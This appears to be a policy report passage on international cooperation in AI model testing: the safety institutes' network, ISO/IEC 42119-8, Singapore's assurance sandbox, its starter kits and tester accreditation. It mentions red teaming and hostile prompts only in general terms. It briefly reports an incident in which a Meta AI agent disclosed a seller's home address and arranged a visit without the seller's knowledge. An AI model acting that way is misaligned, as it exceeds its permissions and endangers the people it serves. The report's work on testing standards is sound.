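The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. Repetition also mattered, because on the easier benchmark the models solved roughly half of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others. The main results from Singapore's strand may therefore be less reliable, since they come from a single run for each model and language. South Korea repeated tests on the larger model in that strand and found no significant effect from temperature. A setting can matter for one model or task and not for another, so institutes have to record all of them to compare results.

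Singapore later ran a smaller test of agents with South Korea, using 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. Singapore AISI reports that agents sometimes completed a task correctly but still mishandled data. A test that checked only whether agents finished the task would have missed those failures.

### The US and the renamed Network

The US led the pilot but isn't listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise. Neither Vij and colleagues nor Seah and colleagues give a reason. The change of administration in Washington in January 2025 may have contributed, but that is a guess based on the dates.

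The US stayed in the Network. Its representatives attended the Vancouver meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, and the UK's cybersecurity strand used code written by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US institute. CAISI also hosted the next meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, where the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and the UK took over as coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from the UK's technology department (DSIT), attributes the new name to a stronger focus on the science of measurement. The same ten members remain.

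The Network's membership has changed less than the American account of its purpose. In 2024 the US hoped that the Network would help avoid "a patchwork of global governance". By February 2026, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the stated aims of CAISI's participation were to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Technical cooperation can continue under either description, but the two exercises that produced most of the evidence on languages and agents don't show whether an American team would have got the same results.

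### The guidance of 2026

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which UK AISI summarised in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should publish enough detail for others to repeat a test, report their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. They hadn't settled how to test a complete AI system, as opposed to the model inside it, or how much evaluators should disclose when their methods could help someone misuse a model.

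In April, Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, promised best-practice guidance on evaluating models by July, as ARY News reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. The Network published it in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It builds on a NIST draft, NIST AI 800-2, so American methods are part of the common guidance even though the US did not take part in two of the exercises. It also recommends software such as Moonshot and its UK institute counterpart, Inspect, and refers readers to IMDA's starter kit for testing applications.

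Several of the guide's instructions address problems that the exercises exposed. Evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may adapt the prompt to each model if they want to know the best it can do. Following this rule would have made the purpose of the three SQuAD2.0 scores clear. Evaluators should tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another that they didn't look at while tuning. They should check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and record the model version, the company serving it, the temperature and whether safeguards were on. According to the guide, results can vary even at a temperature of zero.

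But the guide leaves out much of what the institutes tested together in 2025. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do, such as answering science questions, and excludes red teaming, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. It gives no instructions on translation, although members had agreed in February that languages matter and Singapore had led two exercises on the subject. The common method is therefore most developed for the kind of test used in the 2024 pilot and least developed for the multilingual safety tests in which Singapore has invested most.

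The Network's members have begun to address some of the gaps. Singapore's institute wrote a companion paper on testing whole AI systems. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as covering realistic test environments, representative data and combining rules, AI graders and people. Canada's paper covers what evaluators should disclose, and France's covers what to test first when money and time are short. The Network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

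## From national toolkits to an international testing standard

The crosswalks and joint exercises don't give a company a test that it can run in Singapore and a customer in London can repeat. The crosswalks contain no test method, and the institutes chose the methods for the joint exercises to study particular models. The Network's July 2026 guide comes closer to providing such a test, but it is only advice and leaves out red teaming.

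A published standard is a fixed text with a number, so a buyer can name it in a contract and an accreditation body can check a testing firm's work against it. Governments can also turn a voluntary standard into a legal requirement by citing it in legislation, as Chin, Raho and colleagues (2026) note in *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, a report for the United Nations University.

Joslyn Barnhart, who works on AI standards at Google DeepMind, said on a panel in India in February 2026 that some laws already rely on standards nobody has written, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). On the same panel, Lee Wan Sie, speaking for Singapore's government, named testing first among three areas where standards would help. The other two were disclosure and incident reporting.

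### What ISO/IEC 42119-8 would fix

Singapore's candidate is ISO/IEC 42119-8. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint press release from IMDA and EnterpriseSG, the government's enterprise agency, describes it as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI, with a focus on benchmarking and red teaming.

The formal scope is narrower. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* covers "prompt-based text-to-text" systems, which take a written prompt and return text. These include chatbots, summarisers and code generators, but not image generators. An agent that changes a booking does more than return text, so much of what it does probably falls outside the scope too.

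The British standards body published the full proposal for comment. As BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* explains, current methods for assessing these systems are fragmented, and companies, including model developers, are asking for common ones. Two existing ISO/IEC projects on testing apply to any kind of AI and give only high-level guidance. The new document would add:

- definitions, requirements and guidance for assessing quality, which the proposal takes to include safety
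- an account of what red teaming and benchmarking are each good for, and where each falls short
- methods for analysing and interpreting results
- good practice for documenting a test

The proposal limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker works backwards from a model to its training data. The stated reason is that governments and companies mostly red team with prompts. The proposal cites the safety institutes' joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025 as examples of combining different methods, and Moonshot and Inspect as tools.

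The proposal also excludes "specific quantitative technical details", giving a minimum number of prompts as an example. Without a set minimum, test results can be hard to compare. Suppose a bank's chatbot reveals a customer's data once in every 500 hostile prompts. A tester who sends 50 has about a 10% chance of seeing a leak, while one who sends 5,000 is almost certain to see one. Both could follow the standard and reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

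IMDA and EnterpriseSG expect the standard to make results easier to reproduce and compare. Results will probably be easier to reproduce if testers have to record what they did. Comparing them is harder, because a reader would still have to check the number of prompts, the scoring rule and the settings in each report. That would still be better than having reports that omit these details.

### The route through ISO

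An ISO/IEC project starts as a proposal, and the national standards bodies in the relevant committee vote on it. If they accept it, a working group writes a draft, members comment and vote on later versions, and ISO and IEC publish the result.

Other countries had already agreed to take up the project that Singapore "put forward" in its April 2026 announcement. The first vote on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*. The project page of the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, gives 12 September 2025 as the start of the work and lists it under a joint working group of the ISO/IEC committees for AI (SC 42) and software engineering (SC 7).

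The project also aims to produce a Technical Specification rather than a full International Standard. ISO uses this type of document for subjects that are still developing, or where members can't yet agree on a full standard. Contracts and accreditation schemes can still cite a Technical Specification.

SC 42 held its plenary in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026, its first in the ASEAN region. The organisers expected more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, including delegations from the US, the UK and China. *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said in his opening speech that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace". At a side event the next day, Lee Wan Sie moderated a panel on gaps in AI standards with speakers from NIST, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba (AI Verify Foundation,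 *AI Assurance Exchange*, 2026).

The plenary did not approve the standard. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reported afterwards that the meeting had discussed it, but mentioned no decision. In June 2026 ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, and noted that a working group had prepared a draft.

Part 8 still has several steps to go and has yet to reach a vote as a final draft. An earlier document in the same series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), went through an eight-week vote at that stage. The whole process usually takes several years, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark*.

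NIST is also preparing a draft standard on AI testing, which it plans to pass to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If NIST's draft and Singapore's use the same terms and methods, they could bring American and Singaporean practice closer than any crosswalk has. Otherwise, SC 42 will have to reconcile them, or companies will have two international documents to choose from.

### Benchmarks from MLCommons

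MLCommons, with which Ong signed the 2024 memorandum on shared benchmarks, is helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, which it describes as an attempt to define what makes a benchmark useful. Two other standards in development or use cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples, including Part 3 of the same series, on verification and validation.

Rebecca Weiss, its executive director, told the panel in India that a benchmark has three parts: a taxonomy of risks, a set of test data and an evaluator that scores the answers. The benchmark estimates how likely a given behaviour is under stated conditions. She was clear that the estimate doesn't settle whether a system is safe. The company deploying the system has to decide whether the estimate is good enough, and she expected some sectors to demand far more certainty than others.

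The partnership with Singapore has produced working tests. The AI Verify Foundation put version 0.5 of the MLCommons safety benchmark into Project Moonshot, and the two organisations later released a trial Chinese version of its successor, AILuminate. MLCommons has also partnered with NASSCOM, India's technology trade association, to extend benchmarking across South Asia. These projects provide fixed questions and scoring, which the proposed standard does not specify.

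### The Assurance Pilot, the Sandbox and the Starter Kit

AILuminate tests models, but companies usually sell applications that add their own instructions, documents and safeguards to a model. IMDA and the Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to find out how to test such applications. By May they had paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

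The pilot's main lesson was that testing still depends on human experts. IMDA and the Foundation concluded that these experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results, The Straits Times reported. Shameek Kundu of the Foundation said the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". The automated graders' mistakes in the joint exercises support his caution. Relying on experts also limits what a standard can achieve, because two competent experts may design different tests for the same application.

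The Sandbox that followed made the arrangement permanent. Under IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), an application must be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm, not IMDA, runs the tests. Participants publish the risks they considered, their methods and measures, how they decided what counted as a good result, and the difficulties they met. The test results stay confidential.

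One stated purpose of the Sandbox is to supply material for future testing standards, but the confidentiality rule makes that material less useful. People drafting a standard can learn how a firm tested a chatbot but not how many faults it found, so they have little public evidence on which methods work best. The rule is probably also why companies are willing to take part.

By May 2026 the programme had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The firm Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that junior doctors at Changi General Hospital use to look up treatment protocols and medication doses. Another firm, Vulcan, tested an internal chatbot for Kasikorn Business Technology Group in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters.

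IMDA drew on the pilot for its Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing applications built on language models. It consulted on a draft until 25 June 2025 and released the kit in January 2026. The kit focuses on four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data disclosure, and hostile prompts that get around safeguards. Moonshot supplies tools for running the tests. Sandbox participants don't have to follow the kit, but IMDA and the Foundation ask them to explain which parts they found irrelevant. That feedback could help show which steps suit most applications and which suit only a few.

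### Accrediting the testers

At the April plenary, Choy Sauw Kook of EnterpriseSG said that adoption of a standard "depends on credible testing, certification and accreditation". On 18 May 2026, before ISO had finished its work, Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the AI Verify Foundation runs. Md Nur's *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* quotes her as saying that companies asked to test their systems wonder "who can I trust as a tester?" The Foundation's explanation, in EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), is that there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm.

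Ng named the first five accredited firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. He stressed that accreditation covers specific competencies and doesn't mean a firm can test every type of AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). A hospital looking for a tester therefore has to check what a firm's accreditation covers.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes how assessors check the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. They also look at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and require a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It doesn't guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe, and a test doesn't cover changes made to the system afterwards.

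All of the five firms except PwC had tested applications in the Sandbox's most recent group, so the Foundation had unusually good evidence of their work. But it was also judging firms whose business it helps to promote, because the scheme includes introducing accredited firms to potential customers.

The Foundation mentions no foreign government or accreditation body that recognises the scheme. A British buyer can treat the accreditation as evidence of competence but has no obligation to accept it. Britain's assurance roadmap considers a different route, in which the national accreditation service, UKAS, would accredit assurance firms, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. In August 2026 CREST, an international non-profit for cybersecurity testing, opened its own accreditation for firms that test the security of generative AI, according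 to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

A testing firm that works in both countries could end up applying for several accreditations. Testers would then face the same kind of duplication that the crosswalks were meant to reduce for their clients. ISO/IEC 42119-8 could help because different schemes could assess firms against the same text, though each scheme would still have to decide whether to trust the other's assessors.

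### Keeping up with the models

The proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 passed its first vote in 2025, when chatbots were the obvious thing to test. By October 2026 IMDA had released a second Starter Kit, for agents, with advice from more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes one of the incidents that Ng cited, in which a Meta AI agent handling a Facebook Marketplace sale gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

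To catch such faults, testers using the agent kit examine which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. ISO/IEC 42119-8 could be published after many companies have moved on to systems that it only partly covers.

Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. On the panel in India, he argued in reply that standards for a process can last, while specific evaluations change with the models. A rule that testers must check an automated grader against human judgement should survive several generations of models, whereas a set of 700 prompts may not. This is a good defence of leaving numbers out of the standard, but the more detail the standard omits so that it will last, the harder it becomes to compare two test results.

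Singapore could get around this by keeping the method in the ISO document and the details in benchmarks and kits that it can revise quickly. IMDA already plans to update the agent kit as practice improves. Buyers would then need to cite the version of the kit or benchmark as well as the standard. Lee Wan Sie said in February 2026 that she hoped to advance the testing work in ISO within a year, which looks ambitious if the goal is a published document.

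Applications differ as much as models do. Questions about medication doses are no use for testing a Thai company's internal chatbot, and an error rate that a shop would accept could be dangerous in a hospital. Testers can still follow the same steps for each application: identifying the risks, designing tests for them, checking the scoring and recording the limits. Sharing these steps makes it easier for an outsider to judge a test, although someone who knows the hospital still has to write the questions.

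### Voluntary results and national differences

Regulators may give no weight to even a well-designed test. Singapore's regulators can observe the Sandbox, but participants may decline to involve them, and regulators who do take part aren't expected to offer regulatory certainty. Lee Wan Sie argues that standards are useful even without regulation because companies can use them to stand out. She cites OpenAI, which obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification although it didn't have to. This incentive works when customers ask for proof, but it does little about companies whose customers don't ask or that keep bad results to themselves.

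Governments may supply some of the missing pressure. According to Meserole, several US states require developers of the most advanced models to have a safety framework but don't specify its contents, so standards could do that. Singapore may also go beyond voluntary testing. Lee Li Ying (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, reported Teo's view that AI may eventually need safeguards and standards like those of civil aviation. The following month, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was looking at tougher measures for some applications. Neither report means that Singapore will make ISO/IEC 42119-8 compulsory.

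Differences in law and values are harder to settle in a technical committee. Chin and colleagues compared how the UK, South Korea, China and Singapore approach self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows. They distinguish three kinds of interoperability: technical, which concerns compatible standards; legal, which needs coordinated rules; and ethical, which lets institutions with different moral frameworks work together. Countries can use the same words and still disagree, because terms such as "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definition and their meaning varies with law and culture.

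They recommend a global benchmark for AI safety and security, and consensus-based international standards that don't duplicate each other. They also want the UN to be the main forum for debating AI ethics. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded the research, and the comparison leaves out the United States and the EU. It is therefore more useful for identifying kinds of disagreement than for judging the prospects of a worldwide agreement.

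Their most practical suggestion for testing is that developers disclose how a system works and behaves, and that each institution adopting it judge that description by its own principles. Applied to ISO/IEC 42119-8, this favours detailed findings over pass-or-fail verdicts. If testers report that a chatbot revealed a customer's phone number in three of 1,000 attempts, regulators in Seoul and London can each apply their own privacy law to that finding. Regulators told only that the chatbot passed a privacy test would first have to find out how the testers defined privacy.
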